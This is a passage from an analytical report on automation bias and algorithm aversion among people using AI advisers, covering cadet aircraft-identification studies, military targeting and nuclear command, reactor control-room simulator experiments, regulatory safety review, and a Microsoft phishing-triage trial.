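The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the study gives much higher rates, 8.3% and 18.2%. The main reason is a different denominator. The lower figures divide by all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, while the higher ones estimate the rate when the advice was wrong. About half of the advice was wrong, which roughly doubles the rate even without any adjustment:

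| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher rates better indicate what happens when a system fails. Even these rates include some trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the advice, so the advice could not have misled them. The share of correct first answers that wrong advice overturned would be higher.

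The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, the cadets would have had to reject it in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89%, which is hard to believe of people who had so little trouble with the task in practice.

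The count probably includes cadets who were right to begin with and kept their answer after the AI agreed, and so rejected nothing. If the cadets were right as often as in practice, 77% of the time, this would account for about 199 of the 229 cases and leave only 30 or so real rejections. The number of trials supports this explanation. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have had AI advice. The study's total of 516 is close to that, so it probably covers nearly all of them, not only those in which the AI disagreed with the cadet.

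Counted this way, the aversion rate could hardly have gone above 50% in either group, and it would be close to 50% whenever people rarely switched. The near-identical figures therefore do not show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI. The researchers caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Another problem with calling this aversion is that the advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance, because the researchers randomised whether it was correct. Participants didn't know this, and the researchers had told some of them that the adviser was well tested. But a cadet who could identify 77% of aircraft alone would have done best to ignore the advice completely.

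### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training made them less prone to automation bias, but acknowledge that their study can't prove it. The difference between the groups is probably real, though its cause is much less clear. The difference was statistically significant after the adjustments, and the 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted rates (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians) do not overlap.

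Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The civilians were right in 52% of practice rounds, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a source that seems competent, so some of what the study counts as automation bias may have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer. Adjusting for practice scores should have removed part of this effect, and the difference between the groups remained. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment can't fully account for differences in ability.

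The cadets scored higher on AI background, at 0.41 compared with 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this were the reason, people with more AI background should have made fewer errors, but after the other adjustments, background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. This result is not strong evidence against the explanation, though, because the analysis looked for a straight-line relationship and the nine-country study had found a curve.

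The groups differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one academy, which had already selected them for admission. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for which they received a little course credit. A stronger test would assess cadets before and after a course on AI, or randomly assign some of them to take it first.

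The cadets did pay attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the civilians switched at about the same rate for both. If such descriptions are accurate, this is a good habit. It also means that an undeserved reputation for reliability could mislead cadets more than civilians. (The study's summary table gives higher overall switching rates than its text, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

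Neither group switched significantly more for an AI than for a human. The cadets' switching rates were 6.5% for an AI and 6.1% for a human, and the civilians' were 12.1% and 11.1%. Much of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

None of these experiments tested omission errors, such as failing to notice a real attack because the AI reports nothing unusual. In the aircraft studies, participants without advice had no chance to reconsider, and in Tao's final crisis the AI raised a false alarm. The results for cadets do not show whether trained officers would notice an attack that the AI missed.

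### AI in targeting and nuclear command today

Most military decision-support systems that use AI are still in development, according to Kahn and colleagues, but some are already in heavy use. Before 2026, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to find targets, and performed about as well as a unit that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, Maven played a key part in US attacks on thousands of targets in a short time.

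If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each is responsible for 100 times as much. They can't check each target as thoroughly as their predecessors could unless the software also makes checking much faster. There are no public figures for how often Maven is wrong or how often its users reject its output, so outsiders can't tell whether the users' approval is an effective safeguard.

Mistakes in such systems don't always come from the operator. Early reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, said operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. An operator who correctly applies a loose confidence threshold is not showing automation bias, but the resulting strikes can kill as many people as strikes caused by that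 bias.

Less is known about nuclear command. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects statements by senior US officers, most of which describe plans. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that the US military was developing AI decision-support tools for complex, urgent situations. He wanted staff to be able to give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Other officers proposed using AI to predict maintenance needs, spot cyber threats and choose the safest route for sending orders. TWZ also reports that AI tools already help with nuclear-adjacent work, monitoring US airspace and processing intelligence.

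The officers all said that people would remain in control. Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of plans at the command that runs US bombers and land-based missiles, argued that a person must be in the loop because corrupted data could make the AI's output wrong without anyone being able to tell. He also said that AI would have to identify the most secure communication path because a human operator could not. These two positions are hard to reconcile. A person who can't assess the paths can't check the AI's choice before approving it, unless the system also provides independent evidence, as the separate sensor feeds did in 1980.

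The public can't tell whether AI assessments now reach the officers who judge missile warnings, how often those assessments are wrong, or whether the officers can still see the original sensor data beside them. Russia's arrangements are even harder to assess. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could launch a nuclear strike with only a few people in a bunker involved, under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. According to the National Security Archive, only declassification by Russia could show how the system developed.

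Secrecy also delays the study of errors. The US military had a third false alert in the spring of 1980, on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The public did not learn of it until 2012.

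## Nuclear plant control rooms and safety review

Reactor crews are easier to study than missile-warning officers because they train in replica control rooms, where researchers can stage an accident, repeat it with another crew and record what everyone does. But there is little direct evidence on whether licensed operators follow bad advice from a machine. The experiments that come closest have mostly tested related problems, such as how crews cope when plant equipment fails or an instrument gives a false reading.

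### Where AI advice would enter

When an alarm sounds, a supervisor chooses the written procedure that fits the situation and reads the steps aloud, while reactor operators check the instruments and work the controls. Nystad (2020), in *Humans in incident response*, explains that crews also hold short meetings to compare observations and agree on priorities. Nystad works at IFE, the Norwegian institute that runs the Halden laboratories, where licensed crews take part in simulator experiments.

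Procedures are already a form of advice, and crews follow them closely. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) re-examined simulated emergencies that went beyond what the procedures covered. With some exceptions, the crews still gave priority to following the procedures strictly. Nystad warns that operators can work through a procedure passively instead of forming their own view of what is happening. An AI diagnosis that came with a matching procedure would fit easily into this routine, even though nobody would have checked the diagnosis in advance, the way engineers check procedures.

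An AI could name the likely fault before the supervisor picks a procedure, check readings during the procedure, or answer questions about the plant. A wrong diagnosis would probably do the most harm, because operators would then follow the wrong procedure. Yamani and colleagues describe operators asking a chatbot about the plant's status instead of collecting sensor readings themselves. If the chatbot invents an answer, the operator may believe it and draw the wrong conclusion, or notice the error and stop trusting the chatbot's good answers too. Operators who no longer collect the readings also have fewer chances to notice such errors.

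Operators of new reactor designs may have even less to check their displays against. According to the American Nuclear Society, they may perform few manual actions in routine operation and spend more time monitoring, diagnosing and handling exceptions. They will also have few physical cues, so they will depend entirely on their displays.

### The reactor-crew test of the lumberjack effect

The most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect, the prediction that more automation helps in routine work but hurts when the automation fails, comes from a study of reactor control room crews. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with a computerised procedure system set to three increasing degrees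 of automation. They then had to deal with a valve that failed to close.

More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the failure, nor did it reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose with automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts a fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

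Wickens and colleagues, some of whom had produced the meta-analysis behind the prediction, replied that the experiment did not properly test it. Their most important objection for automation bias is that the aid kept working when the plant failed. The procedure system apparently gave no wrong advice, so the crews had no chance to make an error by following it. They add that if an aid for managing faults keeps working, crews might well perform better as it takes on more of the work.

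The result still has some value despite this objection. One worry about automation is that operators who do less of the work lose track of the plant. If so, they should be slower to deal with a stuck valve even when the aid is working, and that delay could have appeared in the experiment.

Jamieson and Skraaning also did not measure routine performance, so they could test only part of the predicted trade-off. Their measure of situation awareness is questionable because operators had to judge which plant readings were important, not report what the readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the scores may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant.

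Each condition had only eight crews. If the same eight crews work under two conditions, a standard test has only about a 23% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half the standard deviation of the crews' changes between conditions). For an 80% chance, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations. The result is therefore evidence against a very large penalty from automation, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

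Finally, the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect. They reported more "out of the loop" problems as automation increased, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted the ratings because performance had not changed. Self-ratings are weak evidence of awareness, but experienced operators may sense a real problem that a study with eight crews and one kind of fault was too limited to reveal.

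The study offers some reassurance about aids that work, but almost none about aids that give wrong advice. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the lumberjack effect applies in complex workplaces.

A decisive test would require the aid itself to fail, either by recommending a wrong step or by failing to report a critical change. The testers would compare at least two degrees of automation and measure performance both when the aid was right and when it was wrong. They would ask the crews about current plant readings during the event and give them other work that competed for their attention. They would count only the first aid failure each crew encountered, to avoid the first-failure effect.

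Counting only first failures means the test needs more crews, because each crew can provide only one clean observation. Testers would need about 64 crews at each degree of automation, or 128 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. If each crew could work at both degrees, 34 would be enough. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* reports that one licensed crew took part in Halden studies in 2022 and seven in 2023. At seven crews a year, the test would take about 18 years. Plants' own training simulators are a more promising source of crews, and the Halden project has already used them to collect data from three crews.

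### What counts as an automation failure

After the dispute, Skraaning and Jamieson turned to how to define automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that overly narrow or broad definitions make it hard to explain how people respond to failures. Skraaning's *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the automation worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data.

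Skraaning and Jamieson divide failures into several kinds. The examples in this table are invented:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the crew sees |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary: the automation itself breaks | The aid loses power | A blank screen |
| Systemic: the automation runs, but a fault elsewhere misleads it or stays hidden behind it | A controller keeps refilling a leaking tank | A normal water level, until the supply runs out |
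| Human-automation breakdown: the design does not suit the people using it | The aid changes mode without showing it | A normal display, then unexpected behaviour |

They put human and organisational mistakes, such as inadequate training, in a separate group.

A leak hidden by a controller is much more likely to cause an omission error than a blank screen is, because only the blank screen prompts the crew to take over.

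Under this broader definition, the stuck valve in the reactor-crew study could count as an automation failure if the procedure system continued without detecting it, a case Skraaning lists among systemic failures. The study would still not show what crews do when an aid gives them a wrong diagnosis.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that the field needs such a classification to make progress. One concern is that labels can misdirect blame after an accident. "Automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" directs it to the operators, but neither directs it to an organisation that knew about the problem and did nothing. Chiou does think the list could help testers find hazards, especially if a single failure could have several labels. That seems to be its best use, because testers can include a hidden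 leak in a test without agreeing on what to call it.

The newer Halden experiments use hidden failures. Skraaning describes a compact simulator of a small modular reactor, in which operators work alone with the reactor's built-in automation. In an example scenario, automatic systems mask faults, counteract each other or continue their programmed tasks without information about a fault elsewhere. The researchers want to know whether such failures harm performance and, if so, what would help. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2024), a conference programme, lists a talk on the second experiment but gives no results.

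Testing operators individually makes better use of scarce participants, since a crew of three can provide three observations instead of one. But it also removes the crewmates who might catch an operator's mistake.

### When the instruments are wrong

Several experiments have tested a related problem, in which the crew's instruments give false readings. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm took control of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility while making the control room's displays show normal operation. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) reports a pilot experiment on how a reactor crew would cope with similar deception.

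Two licensed operators, one acting as supervisor, spent three days in Idaho National Laboratory's control-room simulator. They faced two kinds of coolant leak. In one, valves opened and let coolant into a system not built for the reactor's full operating pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as happened in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The operators met each leak once with correct instruments and twice with instruments that falsely showed normal conditions. The researchers mixed in unrelated faults so the operators would not learn to expect the leaks.

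The core had enough cooling in every run. False instruments made no significant difference to the operators' workload or to how well they thought they had performed. This is very weak evidence that false readings are harmless, because there was only one crew, and it had two members instead of the usual three to five. The operators also did the runs with correct instruments first, while they were still struggling to find the right panels, which probably made those runs feel harder. Automatic safety systems, rather than the operators, took some of the actions that protected the plant.

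The operators noticed that some readings were inconsistent with their control actions, and once joked that it could be a cyberattack. They spent the first day of the experiment trying to diagnose the faults, then switched to just following the procedures, which they said was more realistic. They explained that in a real plant, the crew makes the plant safe before diagnosing faults.

The procedures are a useful defence against false readings because a crew may be able to shut a plant down safely without knowing which reading is wrong. But the procedures also depend on readings. If a step calls for action only when pressure is high, and an attacker has frozen the gauge at normal, a crew following the procedure correctly won't act when pressure rises.

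Nystad's 2020 account describes a Halden pilot study in which a simulated attack interfered with the turbine's pressure control, which raised the pressure in the reactor, and froze the pressure measurements to hide the change. The operator knew how a reactor normally behaves and realised that something was wrong, but did not suspect an attack. The existing procedures were still enough to bring the plant to a safe state.

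After hearing that there might have been a cyberattack, the operator began to doubt some of the other information. Some of that doubt was justified, but it could also lead to the opposite error, in which a crew distrusts correct instruments and rejects evidence it needs to control the plant.

*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) describes a later test of how a warning affects operators. Eight operators each worked alone through four scenarios, with faults that could have had technical or malicious causes. Before the last two scenarios, they received a warning of a possible cyber incident. The warning made no significant difference to their workload, confidence or how well they thought they understood the situation.

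Three operators raised concerns about a cyberattack in 4 of the 16 runs with a warning, and none did in the 16 runs without one. The warning may not have caused these concerns, because the numbers are small and the operators had also seen more strange faults by the time they received it. If the warning did help, it did not help much, since operators raised no such concern in the other 12 runs after it.

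In interviews, operators from four crews in the United States and Sweden said they would investigate an abnormal reading but would first assume a technical failure, and they had no procedures of their own for a cyberattack. Similarly, five air traffic controllers in a tabletop exercise did not suspect an attack until the last scenario, in which aircraft jumped to earlier positions on the screen and a message from the intruders appeared.

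In June 2025 Nystad and three colleagues presented "Uncertainty and Discomfort in the Control Room", another simulator study, on when a crew would keep a plant running during a cyberattack. The contents list of the American Nuclear Society's *14th Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology* (2025) describes it as exploratory. Such a study can show what crews consider when they make the choice, but it is unlikely to establish how often they choose wrongly. The question is important because either choice can be a mistake. A crew that keeps the plant running may be relying on false readings, but if crews shut down whenever a reading looks odd, an attacker can stop a plant by falsifying a few gauges.

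An AI adviser may not help the crew detect false instrument readings, because it would usually rely on the same instruments. If an attacker freezes the pressure reading, the AI may report normal pressure too. The operator in the Halden pilot caught the problem by knowing how the plant should behave. Operators who leave most of the monitoring to an AI may gradually lose that knowledge.

### Tests of AI advisers

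Most of the recent work on AI advisers for nuclear plants concerns the software rather than how people use it. The American Nuclear Society's June 2025 conference included a session of five papers on human factors and AI. One was the review of research on trust by Yamani and colleagues, another proposed a systems approach to using AI safely, and a third described a Korean system that uses a language model to support plant operation. The other two evaluated tools that predict when equipment will need maintenance. One of these was a heuristic evaluation of a chatbot, in which specialists compare the design with a list of good-practice principles. This method can identify a confusing screen, but it can't show whether an operator would believe a wrong answer from the chatbot.

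Other papers at the conference covered software that diagnoses abnormal events or predicts how an accident will develop. Such software may work very well, but neither its accuracy nor the effort it saves shows how often a crew would catch its mistakes. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) cites a system for the early stages of a nuclear emergency that cut the number of tasks by 95% in scenario tests. The remaining 5% might include checking the software, which could be the hardest task.

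Abbas and colleagues tested 47 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some participants had an AI that detected abnormal conditions and recommended what to do, and others worked without it. The researchers report that the AI improved performance and reduced workload.

The paper's abstract reports that the AI increased situation awareness, but the introduction warns that the AI might reduce it and lead to over-reliance. One possible reason for the inconsistency is that the researchers measured awareness both by self-rating and by asking questions during the task, and the two measures can disagree.

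A 2012 experiment comes closer to the decision a reactor supervisor has to make. In it, 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. The system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%. Good advice can therefore help people choose a procedure, at least if they have little experience. An expert crew might gain less because it would make fewer errors without the system. The average gains also don't show what happens when the system picks the wrong procedure.

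Yamani and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI, and concluded that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect trust in language models. Results from other settings are hard to apply because people relied on automation more when the risk was high in some studies and less in others. The researchers are now comparing university students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory. The comparison should help show how much individual differences matter, but it does not test licensed crews handling an emergency.

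No published experiment appears to have had an AI adviser give a licensed reactor crew a wrong diagnosis. The burst-tube test described earlier in this report would fill that gap. The Halden project's programme for 2024–2026 includes decision-making with aids under uncertainty, so it may produce better evidence. That evidence would be useful soon because, according to *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), cost is pushing designers towards more automation.

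### Safety review

Regulators take months to review a reactor's safety documents, which avoids some of the control room's problems but creates others. Stein acknowledges there is little direct evidence about AI in this work, because regulators have only begun to use it. In the 2026 analysis, Stein instead uses evidence from medicine, aviation and air defence to try to identify problems before they become part of routine practice.

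Slow review allows checks that are almost entirely unavailable to a crew dealing with a burst steam generator tube. Reviewers can ask a colleague or commission a separate calculation, and some decisions go through public comment or a vote by the regulator's commissioners. Reviewers also have to write down their reasons, so other people can challenge them.

The disadvantages develop gradually. Suppose an AI tool checks a reactor application against 2,000 requirements and flags 30 possible problems. The reviewer investigates those 30 and checks a sample of the other 1,970 requirements. The sample reveals no problems, so the reviewer checks fewer on the next application, and after two years checks none. By then the reviewer treats the absence of a flag as proof that the design complies. But the tool may have raised no flag because the wording was ambiguous or because its training data did not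 include that type of reactor.

Safety reviewers also get feedback much more slowly than control room operators. A missed fault in an operating plant may show up within hours, but a missed design flaw may not show up until years after the plant opens, and until then the reviewer's record shows no error.

Reviewers may lose skills as well. Stein's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice disrupted the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not respond as manual recovery required. Stein cautions against attributing the accident to automation bias alone, but uses it to show that skills can become fragile when automation normally handles the task. Reviewers who rarely read a full submission may similarly lose practice, but the comparison is only partial because they would have weeks, rather than the pilots' minutes, to recover it or find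 help.

A shared tool can also repeat the same mistake in every review. Suppose human reviewers miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If five reviewers each check a different application with that flaw, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. An AI tool that cannot detect the flaw would miss it in all five applications, and reviewers who trusted the tool would miss it too. Stein notes that such errors can stay invisible if reviewers consider the AI's conclusions one at a time.

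Evidence from other fields supports some parts of this argument better than others. The medical experiments are good evidence that experts sometimes accept wrong advice even without the usual time pressure. There is much less evidence that checking declines over months or years, because most of the research concerns fast decisions. Stein's claim that extra reviewers may not help draws on experiments like Skitka's, in which pairs of students shared a simulated flight rather than a long technical review with separate stages. The effect in a regulator's office could be smaller than Stein fears, or larger because nobody notices the errors.

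Testing this would be much easier than testing reactor crews. A regulator could take old applications, insert errors that its AI tool misses, and record how many the reviewers find when the tool is new and again two years later. Stein recommends regular blind tests with inserted errors. If reviewers found 80% of the errors at first and 60% later, the regulator would need about 80 inserted errors in each period, or four for each of 20 reviewers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. The regulator should also test some reviewers who have never used the tool, because detection could fall for other reasons, such as a heavier workload or the loss of experienced staff.

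## Security operations centres

Unlike the reactor studies, a 2025 Microsoft trial tested whether professional security analysts followed wrong advice from an AI. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts working without the AI. The harm from such misses depends on where the AI is used between the first alert and the final response.

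### From alert to response

Monitoring software raises an alert when activity on a network matches a rule or looks unusual. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers and other records on what AI can do with these alerts. AI can filter out alerts that are probably harmless, rank the rest, group related alerts into a single incident, and write summaries for the analyst.

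| Stage | What AI may do | If the AI wrongly judges an attack harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Closes alerts | No analyst sees the alert |
| Triage | Ranks the queue | The alert waits, perhaps until nobody has time for it |
| Investigation | Gathers evidence and explains it | The analyst reads a reassuring report |
| Response | Acts, for example by locking an account | The attacker keeps their access |

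If the AI closes an alert before anyone sees it, an analyst can't make an omission error about it. The manager who switched on automatic closing is then the person relying on the AI.

Most of an investigation is spent looking things up. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe analysts at a university checking whether an outside address is known to be malicious, searching the logs for the machine that contacted it, and finding out whose machine it is. Each step uses a different system. Deciding whether the alert is a real intrusion takes only a small fraction of the time.

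Real attacks are also very rare. In one large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, an analyst handling 300 alerts a shift would see one such alert about every 33 shifts. Software that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time, so accuracy is a very poor measure of whether a tool catches attacks.

### The Microsoft trial

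In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which is a reason to examine the favourable conclusions closely, though the paper also reports the results that count against the product.

The 167 analysts came from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 real emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the text of the email and a list of its links. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

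- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the AI's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. The emails it had called malicious came first.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

The AI had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, so Bono had to invent errors. Each queue contained four malicious emails that the AI had flagged, 19 harmless ones that it had cleared, one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The false verdicts came with plausible explanations. If a malicious email impersonated Microsoft 365, for example, its explanation came from the AI's report on a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono told the Aware group that about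 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of these queues.

| Type of email | What the analyst did | With AI verdicts | Without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
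| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Missed it | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The AI helped analysts recognise harmless emails, but it also made them much more likely to miss attacks that it had wrongly labelled safe. Each analyst saw one such email, and the 29-percentage-point increase in misses has a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 46 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

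The 46% may be too low for an analyst who has never seen the AI fail. The false accusation was always among the first five emails, and the false clearance came later. By then, nearly half of the Aware group had already disagreed with the AI about the harmless email, which gave them a reason to be careful.

The order of the emails could also have raised the figure. The Aware group saw the wrongly cleared email after the flagged ones, when they may have been tired or expecting nothing serious, while the control group could see it at any point. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of order from that of the verdicts, but Bono does not report it.

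Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the AI's claims that emails were malicious. They did spend longer on malicious emails than the control group, at 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but two seconds is too short to open and inspect an email's files.) The evidence on emails the AI wrongly flagged is weaker, because the 6-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to +25 and the trial could have missed a substantial effect.

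### A higher threshold, and whether it was a mistake

Signal detection theory helps explain the misses. The table covers only the 20 emails the AI cleared. H is again the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

| | H | F | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| With AI verdicts | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.18 | 0.49 |

Sensitivity changed by only 0.16, which is well within chance for a trial of this size. The criterion moved sharply, meaning that analysts wanted much more evidence before contradicting a "not malicious" verdict. The rates are pooled across analysts, and pooling people with different thresholds usually makes sensitivity look lower than it is for a typical person.

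The higher threshold made sense under the trial's rules. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email, and their pay depended on speed as well as points. One in 20 cleared emails was malicious. With those odds and points, the best criterion is about 1.3, so the aided analysts were still more suspicious than the scoring rewarded. Someone who accepted every clearance would have earned 19 points on those 20 emails, compared with an average of 18.5 for aided analysts and 15.7 for unaided ones.

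In a real SOC, a missed attack probably costs far more than four false alarms. If a miss costs $2,000 and a false alarm costs $20, as assumed earlier, the best criterion would be about −1.4. The analysts should then have been even more suspicious than the control group, so their shift in the other direction would be automation bias.

### Should people read what the AI clears?

Microsoft's product already closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this, arguing that analysts mostly agree with the AI about such emails, so having them read the emails takes a lot of time for little benefit.

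The trial's figures don't fully support that conclusion. If the AI flags 80% of attacks, as it did in these queues, and analysts confirm 88% of those, they catch about 70% of all attacks. If aided analysts also read the emails the AI cleared, they catch 54% of the attacks it missed, which raises the total to about 81%.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Analysts read everything without AI | 79% |
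| Analysts read only what the AI flags | 70% |
| Analysts read everything and see the AI's verdicts | 81% |
| Analysts see the AI's verdicts on flagged emails, then read the rest without being told its verdict | 87% |

The last figure depends on analysts treating the cleared emails as the control group did. They would probably be less careful if they worked out that the AI had already cleared those emails. Still, the figure shows a weakness in Bono's argument, because if analysts agree too readily with a verdict they can see, one remedy is to hide it.

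Bono reports that the fall from 79% to 70% was not statistically significant, and that the estimated fall was 4 percentage points after adjusting for experience. A non-significant result does not show that there was no loss. One of the trial's stated questions was whether the catch rate would stay within about 3 points of manual work, and the adjusted estimate falls outside that range. The trial therefore does not establish Bono's conclusion that the productivity gains left protection unchanged.

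Part of the loss comes from human review. The AI alone would have flagged 80% of attacks, but analysts wrongly dismissed 12% of those it flagged. They also rejected 46% of its false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in a simulation that assumes human reviewers catch 90% of attacks. When people reviewed every alert instead of about an eighth of them, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

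The case for automatic closing is that it saves time. In Bono's study, analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and about four-fifths of the gain came from not having to read the emails the AI had cleared. The AI made no mistakes on the original collection, so that figure is for an AI that makes none. But the collection contained only 11 malicious emails, and a system that missed 24% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of catching all 11. In Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples, accuracy was close to 80%. At that accuracy the gain is still large, at about fivefold, or threefold if a fifth of the emails are malicious.

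About 12% of the emails in the collection were malicious, so 1,000 reported emails would contain about 118 attacks. An AI with 80% accuracy would clear about 880 of the emails, including 24 attacks. Aided analysts would need about 27 hours to read the cleared emails, and they would find 13 of the 24 attacks and raise about 120 false alarms. If an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, the reading and false alarms would cost about $4,000, and finding the 13 attacks would save about $26,000. Reading the cleared emails would be worthwhile until the AI caught about 97% of attacks.

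Human review is much harder to justify for a general alert queue in which one alert in 10,000 is real. If analysts took as long over each alert and had the same error rates, finding one more attack would take about 2,750 hours, generate thousands of false alarms and cost more than $400,000 in total. A SOC can hardly avoid closing most of those alerts automatically. Reported phishing emails are much better suited to human review because employees have already filtered them and a large share are real attacks.

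### Distrust, and the limits of smaller studies

Analysts can also reject good advice. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026), 57 master's students in computer science read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each described a software flaw and recommended rating the chance of exploitation as medium or high. The researchers attributed half of the recommendations to a human analyst with over 15 years' experience and half to an established algorithm with high accuracy. They also reversed the Centre's rating in half of the reports.

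The odds that a student would disagree with the advice were 1.9 times as high when it was labelled as coming from AI (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8). They were 1.4 times as high when the advice was wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). The students therefore responded more clearly to the label than to whether the advice was right. The odds of disagreeing were about half as high for students with security experience as for those without it, but the experienced students were not significantly better at identifying wrong advice.

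This is decent evidence of algorithm aversion among novices, but it has some weaknesses. The Centre rates a flaw by adding up scores for ten questions, and one point can separate medium from high, so some of the "wrong" ratings may have been almost right. In the first of the two student groups, the AI always recommended "high" and the human always recommended "medium", so reluctance to accept high ratings would have looked like distrust of AI. The study also lists conditions with the opposite pairings, which may have balanced this out in the second group.

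The Dutch students distrusted AI advice, while Microsoft's analysts relied heavily on the AI's "not malicious" verdicts. One likely reason is that Bono gave the analysts accuracy figures for each kind of verdict, while the students had only a general assurance. The tasks also differed, since it is easy to dispute a rating of "medium" or "high", while a busy analyst can treat a "not malicious" verdict as a reason to move on.

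Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two focus groups of master's students on six security tasks. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model they liked. The aided group did better on routine questions. On one harmless email, 88% gave the right answer, compared with 18% of the unaided group. Results on the hardest tasks were mixed, and several aided students chose the wrong defence in a question about sharing threat information.

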